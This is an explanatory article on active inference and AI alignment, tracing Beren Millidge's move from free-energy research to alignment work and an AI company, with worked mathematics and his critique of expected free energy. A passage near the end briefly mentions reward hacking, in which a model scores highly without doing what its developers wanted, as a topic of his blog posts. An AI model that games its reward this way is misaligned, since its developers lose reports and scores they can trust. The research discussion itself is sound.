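# Researchers who moved between active inference and AI alignment, and what they carried across

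## What are active inference and alignment research, and what counts as moving between them?

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as one process of probabilistic inference. Karl Friston, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London, and his collaborators developed it from the mid-2000s onwards. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. The two fields have separate origins, but both need an account of what an agent is and how it comes to favour one outcome over another. A few researchers have worked in both, by changing jobs, taking up the other field's theory, or writing papers with people in the other field.

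### Predictive processing

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the prediction error to correct itself. Higher layers of the brain send predictions down, and lower layers send back mainly the errors. This reverses much of the picture most cognitive scientists held for decades, in which light strikes receptors in the eye and the signal flows one way, becoming more abstract at each successive layer of the brain.

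Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, trace the idea to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who noticed that people see far more than the nerves of the retina supply. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the eye, so the image alone doesn't determine which is there. The brain has to use prior knowledge to infer the cause, such as the knowledge that objects stay the same size as they move away.

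That knowledge takes the form of a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden causes in the world produce what an agent observes. It combines a prior, which gives the probability of each state of the world before any evidence arrives, with a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation if the world is in a given state. The model goes from causes to sensations, and perception inverts it to infer causes from sensations. Adams and colleagues describe the brain's version as a hierarchy in which, during reading, the meaning of a phrase predicts words, the words predict letters, and the letters predict lines and edges. Errors in the predictions at one level are used to correct the level above.

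### From prediction to action

Active inference is the theory that agents choose their actions by the same kind of inference that produces their beliefs. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, gave an example in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. A person's brain predicts that their hand will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. The hand is empty, so there is a prediction error. The brain can remove the error either by giving up the prediction or by moving the hand to grasp the cup, which makes the prediction true.

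Adams and colleagues propose that the motor cortex produces the grasp by sending the spinal cord a prediction of the sensations expected from the arm and hand, whereas in the conventional account it sends the muscles a command. In their account, the spinal cord compares this prediction with signals from sensors in the muscles, and the difference drives the motor neurons until the muscles reach the predicted length. This circuit, which also produces the knee-jerk reflex, corrects errors about the limb's position by moving the limb, while errors about what the eye sees lead the brain to change its prediction.

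Filan was not convinced that this makes perception and action the same thing. Philosophers have long separated beliefs, which ought to change to fit the world, from desires, which prompt people to change the world. And if the prediction is only that a cup will appear in the visual field, looking at a picture of a cup would satisfy it. Kulveit explains the grasp by saying that the brain conditions on the future state. It assumes that the hand will be holding a cup and infers what the muscles are most likely to be doing now. Higher layers settle the rough movement and lower layers fill in the detail. Part of the solution to the picture problem must be that the prediction covers more than sight, since a picture has no weight or warmth. But the theory also has to specify which predictions change in response to evidence and which stay fixed, and that requires a measure of error.

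### Variational free energy

In active inference, surprise is a technical term for the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under the agent's generative model, −ln P(o). *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a fish, which is usually in water and will not survive long in the highly improbable state of being out of it. To stay alive, an organism should therefore keep surprise low. It cannot compute surprise directly, because that would mean summing over every state of the world that could have produced the observation.

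What it can do is minimise variational free energy, a computable upper bound on how surprising an observation is under its generative model. *Neural dynamics under active inference* (2020) gives the formula in a simple form:

F = E[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)] = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E[ln P(o | s)]

Here s is the hidden state of the world, o is the observation, P is the generative model, and Q is the agent's current belief about s. E is an average under Q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match.

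The term KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] is the complexity: how far the agent has moved its belief away from its prior. The term E[ln P(o | s)] is the accuracy: how well the belief accounts for the observation. Minimising F therefore means looking for what *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes as the most accurate explanation that is minimally complex. Rearranging the formula shows why F is a bound:

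F = −ln P(o) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)]

A divergence is never negative, so F cannot fall below the surprise. F equals the surprise when Q is exactly the belief given by Bayes' rule.

An example with invented numbers shows how perception and action affect F differently. Suppose the prior probability of a cup in the hand is 0.9, and the palm feels pressure with probability 0.95 if the cup is there and 0.05 if it is not. If the palm feels nothing and the agent keeps its belief at 0.9, complexity is zero but accuracy is low, and F is 2.70. If the agent updates by Bayes' rule, its belief in the cup drops to 0.32 and F drops to 1.97. This equals the surprise of feeling nothing, so no other belief can lower F further. If the hand then closes around the cup and the palm feels pressure, the surprise is only 0.15. Buckley and colleagues make the same point in general terms, that perception tightens the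 bound on surprise but only action can lower the surprise itself.

This mathematics is also used outside neuroscience. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* that variational free energy is the negative of the "evidence lower bound" used in statistics and machine learning. A person trained in active inference has therefore learned techniques that machine learning researchers use every day. Active inference adds a second quantity for choosing among plans, expected free energy, which combines preferred outcomes with information gain. This approach is closely related to control as inference, which treats reinforcement learning as a problem of inferring good actions by conditioning a probabilistic model on success.

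### Fixed priors

The basic framework described so far does not push an agent towards food or warmth. An agent that lets its belief in the cup fall to 0.32 has accepted that its hand is empty, and it has no reason to reach for anything. Kulveit told Filan that an active inference system with nothing added would explore a little and then try to make its surroundings more predictable.

The usual remedy is a fixed prior, a belief that does not update on evidence and so drives the agent to change the world until the belief comes true. Fixed priors serve as goals in active inference. In Kulveit's example, when a person's body temperature drops, the brain keeps predicting a normal temperature, and the error persists until the person acts to correct it. Kulveit considers the name very unfortunate, understandably, since evidence normally revises a prior.

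Evolution cannot have fixed a prior about teacups. Kulveit guesses that it fixed priors about a few simple bodily variables and that people learn the rest. Someone who has learned to associate ten degrees outside with wearing a sweater expects to be wearing one in that weather, and this expectation functions as a goal when they leave the house. On this view, the prediction about the teacup is also learned, and it builds on older circuitry that deals with something like thirst.

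Most theories of decision keep a model of what will happen separate from a ranking of what would be good, but active inference merges them into a single function, as *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) explains. Da Costa and colleagues conclude that an active inference agent has no native reward function, because its model of the world already contains its preferences. Those preferences need not be good ones, since the equations would work just as well for an agent with a disastrous fixed prior. Buckley and colleagues identify an implicit assumption that an organism's built-in expectations favour its survival, perhaps because evolution selected them.

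### The free energy principle and active inference

The free energy principle is Friston's broader claim that one can describe anything that persists as performing approximate Bayesian inference about its surroundings. In his doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), Beren Millidge states it for self-organising systems "of any type and on any scale".

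In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) model the world as states that change partly by law and partly at random. They define a "thing" as a set of states with a boundary, known as a Markov blanket. Given the state of the boundary, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other. A thing that lasts keeps returning to a characteristic range of states. From these premises they derive that the inside of the thing behaves as if it were inferring the outside, and that the states through which it acts serve the same end. Their derivation takes the thing's existence as given, whereas biologists often ask what a thing must do in order to exist.

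They call the free energy principle "(almost) tautological" and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which does not explain how to throw a ball. In a footnote, they credit Millidge with suggesting, in a personal communication, that Noether's theorem might be a better analogy. They think the principle yields a falsifiable theory only when someone commits to a specific generative model for a specific system. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) makes the same distinction, defining a principle as a set of consistent statements within a formal system and a theory as something that ties such statements to observable events and can therefore turn out wrong.

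The principle can still be criticized, because a theorem can be true and apply to very little. The reference page on the subject at LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, rightly says the question is whether the principle's assumptions hold for a given system. One assumption is that the random fluctuations inside a thing, outside it and at its boundary are independent of one another.

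Evidence could show that active inference is wrong as a theory of how brains or other agents work. For example, Adams and colleagues propose that the motor cortex sends predictions rather than commands. If so, its downward connections should resemble those of the visual system, which modulate activity more than they drive it. Under the conventional theory, the motor connections should drive activity. Adams and colleagues report that the anatomy fits their view almost exactly. This is decent evidence, though not the strongest kind, because they set out to explain a resemblance that anatomists had already noticed.

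Researchers still dispute whether active inference is testable. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) treats it as falsifiable and cites recent attempts to tell it apart from rival theories of cognition, but also reports that some researchers think its predictions differ too little from those of other theories for it to count as falsifiable. Kulveit, who builds on the theory, regards predictive processing as fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists and active inference as more disputed, and he suspects that trying to explain all living things with it may be too ambitious. He compares the mathematics to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were still unsure which formulations were equivalent.

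Researchers also use the labels in more than one sense. Da Costa and colleagues use "active inference" both for a physical description of systems in general and for a framework for simulating agents. So an alignment researcher who reports having taken up Friston's ideas may mean the theorem, a design for an agent, or little more than the vocabulary.

### The two communities

The active inference community is small and has a few centres. The oldest is Friston's group at University College London, which five of the seven people who wrote the 2022 exposition listed as an affiliation. Another is the University of Sussex, where Christopher Buckley, Anil Seth and Simon McGregor worked on the 2017 mathematical review.

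A third was the company VERSES, which employed Friston as chief scientist and tried to build commercial AI on the theory. In June 2026 VERSES (2026) announced that it would stop AI research and development, citing limited capital and the time it would need to generate revenue, and that it had accepted Friston's resignation. Stanhope AI, which the neuroscientist Rosalyn Moran co-founded, still builds on active inference, and the Active Inference Institute's *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026) advertised a mainly online symposium for that November.

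Active inference researchers meet at a yearly workshop, IWAI. The site for IWAI's *6th International Workshop on Active Inference* lists editions from 2020 onwards, the first two of them virtual. Attendance rose from 120 in 2024 to 176 in 2025, and the number of papers from 54 to 76, according to VERSES's *Reflections on International Workshop on Active Inference 2025* (2025). VERSES sponsored the workshop and had an interest in presenting the field as a growing movement, but even by its figures the field is small. Lanillos (2026), in *7th Int. Conf. on Active Inference IWAI2026*, announced the next edition for Madrid in October 2026. Three of the nine people on its organising committee gave VERSES as their affiliation, which suggests that the field stood to lose a lot when the company gave up its research.

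Alignment research is a less clearly defined field. Its practitioners work at companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and in university groups. Much of the discussion is public, on LessWrong and its more specialised sister site, the Alignment Forum. People post arguments there without peer review and readers respond in the comments, whereas the active inference workshop puts full papers through double-blind review and publishes them in a Springer series. Someone tracing an idea is therefore more likely to find half-formed thoughts and changes of mind in the forum posts than in the proceedings, which mostly contain results.

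The Alignment Forum and LessWrong both have reference pages on active inference. The Alignment Forum's page describes active inference as a generalisation of predictive processing, and the free energy principle as a generalisation of active inference. LessWrong's longer page mentions a proposal to approach alignment by building ecosystems of collective intelligence. The pages are evidence of interest in active inference, but not of its influence on alignment research. Kulveit complained to Filan that much of what alignment writers had worked out about language models repeated concepts from active inference and predictive processing under new names, including the popular idea of treating the models as "simulators".

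### Three kinds of traffic

The most obvious way to move between the fields is to change jobs. The evidence is a dated affiliation on a paper, a staff page or an employer's announcement. These records are reliable but imprecise, because papers often come out long after the work and people can hold several posts at once. The 2024 paper with Da Costa, for example, listed Friston at both VERSES and University College London. A new job also doesn't show that a researcher brought ideas from the old field. An alignment team might hire an active inference researcher for skill in programming or variational methods, and the researcher might never mention free energy again.

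Ideas can also move between the fields when researchers adopt the other field's theory without leaving their own. Citations are the natural evidence for this, but people cite for many reasons, including courtesy. A better test is whether the argument still works without the borrowed part. If "pursues its goals" could replace "minimises free energy" with no loss, the researchers have borrowed only a phrase. Kulveit's complaint about reinvention points to another error, which is mistaking independent work for borrowing. Two fields that both draw on Bayesian statistics will sometimes arrive at the same idea independently, so a resemblance does not establish borrowing unless there is also some sign of contact.

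Joint work is the easiest to identify because it produces co-authored papers. The 2024 paper on alignment by Da Costa and colleagues has authors from VERSES and University College London, as well as from Charles University in Prague, Oxford and the Mila institute in Montreal. But affiliations don't show which research community each author belongs to, so one has to look at what they had published before. It also matters whether the same people write together again, since a single paper may come from one conversation at a workshop.

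One career can include all of these, and different records may show them in different orders. A researcher may publish on alignment for a year before taking a job in it, or may take the job and keep publishing active inference papers from their previous job.

Affiliations, citations and author lists don't show why researchers moved. The main source for motives is what researchers have written or said about themselves, but even honest accounts need some care because the person giving them knows how things turned out. People tend to describe the interests that led to their later work as the start of the move, and to leave out interests that led nowhere and practical causes such as a grant running out or a friend who was hiring. Someone who has left a field also has a reason to remember its faults as the cause of leaving, and someone who has brought ideas from it has a reason to remember them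 as decisive. Kulveit, for example, told Filan that the "simulators" posts were part of the motivation for his paper comparing language models with active inference agents, but he said this after the paper was out. The best check on such a recollection is what the same person wrote at the time, before the outcome was known.

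## How did Beren Millidge go from active inference to alignment and then to an AI company?

Beren Millidge's move is the best documented, because he publishes a detailed CV and writes candidly about his choices. His CV lists a doctorate at Edinburgh from 2017 to 2021, a visiting fellowship at Sussex from January 2020, and a postdoctoral position at Oxford from April 2021. From February 2022 he also worked for VERSES, the active inference company, as a consultant on vision, robotics and logistics. He left both Oxford and VERSES in September 2022 to become head of research at Conjecture, a London startup that set out to solve alignment. In May 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and he left in July to co-found Zyphra, a company that trains AI models.

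### How he got into active inference

Millidge's memoir covers his doctorate month by month, using a diary he kept at the time. He wrote most of the memoir in 2021 and published it in 2023 with a new closing section. He also added some later remarks to the older text, such as a note that one project was "still not out yet in 2023", so it isn't always clear which year an opinion dates from.

Millidge's first degree, at Oxford, was in psychology, philosophy and linguistics. When he began a master's in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh in 2016, he could barely program. He scored zero on a set of mathematics questions meant to warn unprepared students off one of the courses, but he took the course anyway. While straying from his dissertation topic, he came across the free energy principle and predictive coding. Predictive coding, the mathematical model behind predictive processing, is a network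 in which each layer predicts the activity of another and learns by reducing its own local errors.

Millidge spent much of the first year of his doctorate on a startup that never found investors, then drifted between side projects on eye movements and animal calls. In November 2018, with no publishable work, he decided to concentrate on predictive coding and the free energy principle because they were the only topics that had held his interest for more than a year.

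Millidge emailed Christopher Buckley at Sussex, which led to a talk there in July 2019 and then a year in Buckley's group. Buckley helped him with the mathematics, and Alexander Tschantz, another doctoral student, taught him how to make reinforcement learning work in practice. Millidge's CV lists ten papers for 2020, all of them with Buckley and Tschantz. In June 2021 Friston, as external examiner, passed his thesis without corrections.

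### Why he left academia, and why he chose alignment

Millidge left academia in large part for reasons unrelated to alignment. Five months after joining Conjecture, Millidge (2023) wrote in *Intellectual progress in 2022* that he had already gained most of what he could from academia and should have left sooner, perhaps straight after his doctorate.

He had also lost faith in his subject as a route to better AI. In October 2020 he turned down an offer from Entrepreneur First, a programme that funds new startups, and took the Oxford post, partly because he disliked the programme's terms and partly because he thought predictive coding might be the future of neuroscience. In a part of the memoir that he dates to mid-2021, he writes that predictive coding and active inference "did not turn out to be vital insights for ML progress". If he really wrote this in 2021, he was already disappointed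 a few months into a job on predictive coding, and he stayed for another year. In the harsher closing section, from 2023, he recalls constantly thinking he was on the edge of a breakthrough in neuroscience, and says it now seems unlikely that predictive coding can provide one. By then he had also published technical criticisms of active inference, but he doesn't give them as a reason for leaving.

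The start of his interest in alignment is harder to date. He had read LessWrong on and off since 2013 without posting, because the forum intimidated him. By the time he started his master's, he thought AI was important and potentially dangerous. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, he spent a lot of time thinking about its implications. That autumn he began to follow EleutherAI, an online group working on open language models, but he never joined in, which he later called a big mistake.

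At the time, Millidge planned to respond to GPT-3 by founding a startup, so all this was probably not the start of a move into alignment. In *Intellectual Progress in 2023*, Millidge (2023) wrote that before Conjecture he had "largely not thought about these issues deeply". He had simply absorbed the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation with a very pessimistic view of the problem, as the default for someone who read LessWrong for fun.

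His forecast did change in 2022, when he came to expect strongly superhuman AI within about three to ten years. He described Conjecture's work as important for that reason, but he doesn't say whether the forecast changed before or after he took the job. Judging from the record, his main motives were probably academia's diminishing returns and his wish to be closer to the technology. His detailed views on alignment came later, once alignment was his job, and he started posting on LessWrong only when it became part of his official duties.

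### The skills he took with him

Millidge's CV lists variational inference, graphical models and reinforcement learning among his areas of expertise. He learned most methods by implementing them. In May 2020, for example, he wanted to show that predictive coding can approximate backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, which calculates how much each connection contributed to the final error. To test this, he wrote backpropagation from scratch for two kinds of network and gained a very good understanding of it. A leading conference rejected the resulting paper, but it became his most popular one.

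He also learned to write quickly. The first draft of his first accepted paper took about two weeks. By early 2021 he could research and write a predictive coding review of more than 50 pages in the same time. This was useful at Conjecture, where researchers published much of their work as forum posts.

Millidge had much less experience with large language models. In his review of 2022, he says that at Conjecture he learned how they work and how engineers train them, partly by "osmosis" from the people around him. So during his doctorate he learned to pick up a new kind of model and experiment on it, but he didn't learn about the models that alignment researchers cared about most.

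### The interpretability work at Conjecture

Millidge managed four full-time researchers and two interns at Conjecture and worked mainly on interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network computes internally. His CV lists three pieces of this work, all from 2022.

He wrote the best known with his colleague Sid Black, and it heads the list of top posts on Millidge's LessWrong profile. Its title gives the finding: "The singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable". A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, stores what it has learned in large matrices of numbers called weights. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, rewrites a matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

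W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads one input direction, v, and writes one output direction, u, with strength σ. The parts are ordered by strength. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. Millidge and Black compared these directions with the model's vocabulary to see which words each one matched most closely. The top words for a direction often shared an obvious theme. The method takes little compute because it needs only the weights and no further training.

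People judging whether a list of words has a theme may see one because they hope to, but other researchers found something similar. Davis Brown reported that the singular directions in image models were sometimes easier to interpret than individual neurons. Like Millidge and Black, Brown also found that the strongest direction was systematically harder to interpret than the rest. In one image model, it tended to encode a fur or hair texture, which is common to many kinds of pictures.

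Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Millidge worked on a different obstacle, known as superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things. Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each pattern of activity using a few entries from a long dictionary of directions. It minimises

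‖x − Df‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where x is the pattern of activity, D is the dictionary, f gives the strength of each entry, and λ sets the penalty for using entries. The first term rewards an accurate description and the second a short one. On artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features, the autoencoder could recover them if they chose the settings well. The third piece, on what its authors called the "polytope lens", studied networks by way of the regions within which they behave linearly.

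None of this work required knowledge of active inference or free energy. SVD is nineteenth-century linear algebra. The sparse autoencoder is more closely related to active inference, because the two terms in its loss correspond to accuracy and complexity in variational free energy. Free energy reduces to this loss, up to constants, under the assumptions of Gaussian noise and a prior that favours values near zero, and when a single best guess replaces the belief Q. Someone with Millidge's training would find this familiar. But neuroscientists were using the same formula to model vision in the 1990s, before Friston developed active inference, and the method involves no actions or plans.

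Of the two main methods, sparse autoencoders, which Millidge helped to explore in 2022, have since become standard. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, a paper from 2026, describes work on transformers as commonly relying on extra trained models of this kind. It proposes SVD, the other method, as the alternative, on the grounds that sparse autoencoders introduce approximation errors and take a lot of computing power.

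*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) cites Millidge and Black's SVD work for the observation that singular directions are often interpretable, and *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, a tutorial, gives the finding as a reason for interpretability researchers to learn SVD. Millidge probably contributed little to the success of sparse autoencoders. He was the last of three authors on an early report about them, and his CV lists no interpretability papers after 2022.

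### From Conjecture to Zyphra

In February 2023 Millidge predicted that his time at Conjecture would start to bring diminishing returns in six months to a year, but he left three months later. He was one of four co-founders of Apollo Research, where he helped raise money, choose a direction and hire the first team, but he stayed only about two months.

He had wanted to run a startup for much longer than he had worked on alignment. During his doctorate he built an app, looked into a business based on eye tracking, and worked on a product idea after GPT-3 came out. He later judged that they failed mainly because he knew no investors. At Conjecture he saw up close how a startup raises money and hires people, which he had not seen in academia.

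His view of the risks had changed too. By December 2023 Millidge thought that language models were not inherently dangerous on their own and that developers could align them fairly easily. He expected more trouble from autonomous agents with drives of their own, and from an economy that gradually stopped needing people. He argued that alignment would be solved once it was "a practical engineering problem PhD students can tinker with", which requires open models. Someone who believes this can reasonably see building open models as good for safety. Millidge was also a co-founder of an AI company when he made this argument, so he had an interest in its being true. But in February, while still at Conjecture, he had noted that his views were moving away from the LessWrong consensus, and he suspected that his own contrarianism was partly to blame.

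Zyphra began with about 10 million in investment and a team with no experience of training models near the state of the art. In *Intellectual Progress in 2024*, Millidge (2025) reported that by the end of 2024 the company had released small language models that beat rivals from Meta and Mistral, for well under $1 million in computing costs. He was managing about 20 people and spending four to six hours a day in meetings. By then he was proudest of skills he had learned on the job, such as hiring, negotiating for computing power, finding good data and debugging training runs.

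Millidge was still at Zyphra in 2026, when the chipmaker AMD named him as co-founder and chief scientist in a case study of ZAYA1-8B, a reasoning model that Zyphra trained on AMD hardware. In August, his website still described him as leading the technical teams at Zyphra, "an open superintelligence company". By November, the company was selling cloud computing, releasing models and testing an AI agent for office teams. Its research posts from that autumn are mostly about making models faster and cheaper, though one, on how models keep track of word order, comes close to interpretability.

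Millidge now writes about alignment outside his main job. His blog posts from 2025 and 2026 discuss reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, and whether an AI should be obedient or have good values of its own. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* credits his May 2024 post, written when he was already at Zyphra, with pointing out that synthetic training data could help with alignment.

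### What his publications show

Millidge's CV lists 63 publications up to 2024. The table groups them by main subject, based mostly on their titles. A few could go in either of the first two subject columns. The last column counts the papers he wrote with Buckley or Friston, whatever the subject.

| Year | Active inference and free energy | Predictive coding and brain-inspired learning | Interpretability | Language models at Zyphra | Other | Total | With Buckley or Friston |
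|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2020 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2021 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2022 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 5 |
| 2023 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 2024 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 3 |

Millidge's work had shifted away from active inference before he left academia. Only two of the 17 items from 2022 are mainly about active inference, while twelve are about predictive coding and related models of learning, the subject of his Oxford post. Three of the 2022 preprints appear again as journal articles in 2023 or 2024, so the total for 2022 slightly overstates his output.

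Millidge continued to publish with Buckley or Friston after he moved to Conjecture, with four joint papers in 2023 and three in 2024. At least three of the seven grew out of earlier work. He started one, about a faster form of predictive coding, in March 2020, and it reached a journal in 2023. Another from 2023 is a reply to comments on a 2021 paper. The third, a model of how animals move in groups, came out in 2024, four years after he began helping with its mathematics. The CV doesn't show when he worked on the other four, so some could come from new collaboration. But at the end of 2023 he described his output as much diminished and mentioned papers "still in the pipeline" from academia, which suggests that most of the seven were left over from his old job.

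Millidge's more recent papers have a different group of co-authors. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Zyphra, IBM and AMD, and Millidge is one of its two corresponding authors. In March 2026 Zyphra announced a memory design by Millidge and three others that stores only the words a simpler network fails to predict. Zyphra presents the design as a way to save memory, not as a theory of the brain. It closely resembles predictive processing, in which the brain passes on mainly its errors, and Millidge had studied models of memory at Oxford, but engineers have also long compressed data in this way.

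In August 2025 Millidge wrote a post about AI consciousness after discussing the subject with Anil Seth, a former collaborator at Sussex. He reported that they mostly disagreed.

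## What did Millidge find wrong with active inference, and do his arguments hold?

Millidge started his doctorate hoping that active inference would improve on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn reward. By the end he thought that the two hardly differed, and that active inference's one apparent advantage, a built-in drive to explore, did not follow from its own principles. He developed these arguments in papers with Buckley, Tschantz and Seth, and gave an overall assessment in 2024.

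### Replacing the tables with neural networks

When Millidge began, active inference researchers mostly stored an agent's generative model in tables. One table gave the probability of each observation in each state, and another the probability of moving between states under each action. Tables keep the inference close to exact, but they grow quickly. A grid of 100 squares with four actions needs 100 × 100 × 4 = 40,000 transition probabilities, which a computer can handle easily. A screen of 20 by 20 black-and-white pixels can show more than 10¹²⁰ different images, which is too many for a table to have a row for each.

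Deep reinforcement learning gets around this with neural networks, which estimate the numbers from the input instead of looking them up. Millidge did the same for active inference. His agents could then handle small reinforcement learning tasks about as well as deep reinforcement learning agents.

Millidge later decided that he had misunderstood the problem. At its most abstract, active inference treats rewards as probabilities and infers which actions to take. The size of the task it can handle is limited by the kind of generative model the researcher picks, not by that idea. Two agents built from the same kind of network should perform about equally well, whichever theory their designers had in mind.

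This is convincing up to a point, but similar scores on small tasks don't show that two methods are the same. A better way of exploring would matter most where rewards are rare and hard to find. Millidge had to compare the mathematics of the two methods to settle whether they were the same.

### Control as inference

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, set active inference beside control as inference, which recasts reinforcement learning as a problem of probabilistic inference. Control as inference adds an extra variable to the agent's model, O, which equals 1 if the agent did well at a given moment. Its probability depends on the reward r for taking action a in state s:

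P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

If hot tea earns a reward of 0 and cold tea −2, hot tea counts as doing well with probability 1 and cold tea with probability 0.14. To choose an action, the agent assumes that it does well throughout (O = 1) and infers what it must have done to succeed. This assumption works like evidence and doesn't make the agent's model of tea and kettles any less accurate.

An agent that chooses its actions by assuming it will succeed can take reckless risks because it expects to be lucky. For example, someone who assumes that they will win the lottery will infer that they should buy a ticket. Researchers usually prevent this by not letting the agent revise its beliefs about how the world responds to its actions.

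Active inference has no extra variable. The designer builds the reward into the agent's prior over observations, so that the agent expects what it prefers:

P̃(o) ∝ exp(r(o))

The tilde marks a biased distribution. With the same two rewards, the agent expects hot tea with probability 0.88 and cold tea with probability 0.12. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 2, as the rewards do, so both methods rank the cups the same way. In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge says the difference is that active inference encodes goals through priors, while control as inference encodes them through conditioning.

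This choice affects the rest of the objective. Both methods favour plans with high expected reward. Control as inference also favours states that produce predictable observations, and it explores by making the agent's actions somewhat random. Active inference instead explores by favouring plans from which the agent expects to learn something.

Millidge and his co-authors tested how much depends on where the reward goes by building a version of active inference that puts it in the likelihood, P(o | s), instead of the prior. Its objective is identical to the one control as inference uses when an agent can see the full state of the world.

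Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from optimal control theory and derives an equivalent of active inference. By 2026 the point was uncontroversial enough that *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* could introduce active inference as a form of control as inference without arguing for it.

However, Millidge's account of how close the two are has varied. The 2020 paper says that they lead to "two distinct families of algorithms" that behave differently. In 2024 he called active inference and reinforcement learning essentially isomorphic, meaning they share the same mathematical structure, and said that methods from either can be used directly in the other. Both statements can be true. The general framework can express either objective, but the standard objectives differ because only active inference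 rewards information gain. Whether active inference offers anything of its own therefore depends on where the information-gain term comes from.

### Expected free energy and the free energy of the future

An active inference agent compares plans by their expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, define it for a plan π as

G(π) = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln P̃(o, s)]

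Here Q(s | π) is the agent's belief about the state it will be in if it follows the plan, before it makes the next observation. The biased model P̃(o, s) is P̃(o) multiplied by Q(s | o). In other words, it combines the observations the agent prefers with its ordinary beliefs about what each observation would reveal. E is an average over the states and observations that the plan is likely to produce. The formula splits into two parts:

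G(π) = −E[ln P̃(o)] − E[KL[Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s | π)]]

The first part is small when the plan leads to preferred observations. The second part, the expected information gain, measures how far the next observation is likely to shift the agent's belief. It is subtracted, so an agent that minimises G looks for information.

Friston and his collaborators usually justify this quantity with an argument about consistency. If an organism minimises free energy, it must expect to choose plans that will keep its free energy low. It can't know its future observations, so it has to use an expected value. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley object that this argument doesn't say which formula gives the free energy of a future observation. They propose a more literal extension of variational free energy, which they call the free energy of the future:

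FEF(π) = E[ln Q(s | o) − ln P̃(o, s)]

The two formulas differ only in their first term. Variational free energy compares the agent's model with its belief after an observation, and so does the free energy of the future. Expected free energy uses the belief from before the observation. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

G(π) = FEF(π) − E[KL[Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s | π)]]

Expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. The information gain term doesn't follow from ordinary variational inference but is added by definition.

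The paper's second argument is about bounds. Variational free energy is never lower than surprise, and the free energy of the future is likewise never lower than the surprise an agent should expect under its preferences, −E[ln P̃(o)]. Expected free energy subtracts the information gain, so it is usually lower than this expected surprise. It is higher only when the error in the agent's approximate beliefs exceeds the information gain. An agent can therefore lower its expected free energy without reducing its expected surprise, even though the free energy principle requires it to reduce expected surprise.

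### A hidden coin

In a simple example of the difference, a fair coin lies under a cup. If the agent looks, it sees which side is up. If it doesn't look, it gets a signal that reads "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, whatever the coin shows. The agent likes both observations equally, so P̃(o) is ½ for each.

Before observing anything, the agent gives heads a probability of ½ under either plan. If it looks, it will be certain afterwards, so Q(s | o) = 1 and P̃(o, s) = ½ × 1 = ½. If it doesn't look, it will still be at ½, and P̃(o, s) = ½ × ½ = ¼. Putting these numbers into the definitions gives:

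| Plan | Expected surprise | Information gain | Free energy of the future | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 1 − ln ½ = ln 2 | ln ½ − ln ½ = 0 |
| Do not look | ln 2 | 0 | ln ½ − ln ¼ = ln 2 | ln ½ − ln ¼ = ln 2 |

The free energy of the future is the same for both plans, so an agent that minimises it has no reason to look. Looking lowers expected free energy by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), which is the information in a fair coin toss.

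The paper also makes a stronger claim, that the free energy of the future "actively discourages exploratory behaviour", but that quantity doesn't do so in this example. The claim comes from another way of writing the formula, in which information gain appears as a penalty beside a term for how well the state predicts the observation. Looking adds 0.69 nats to the penalty, but under the paper's own definition of the biased model, it improves the other term by exactly as much. The argument shows only that minimising free energy gives an agent no reason to seek information for its own sake. That is still a problem for active inference researchers, who present exploration as a natural consequence of the theory.

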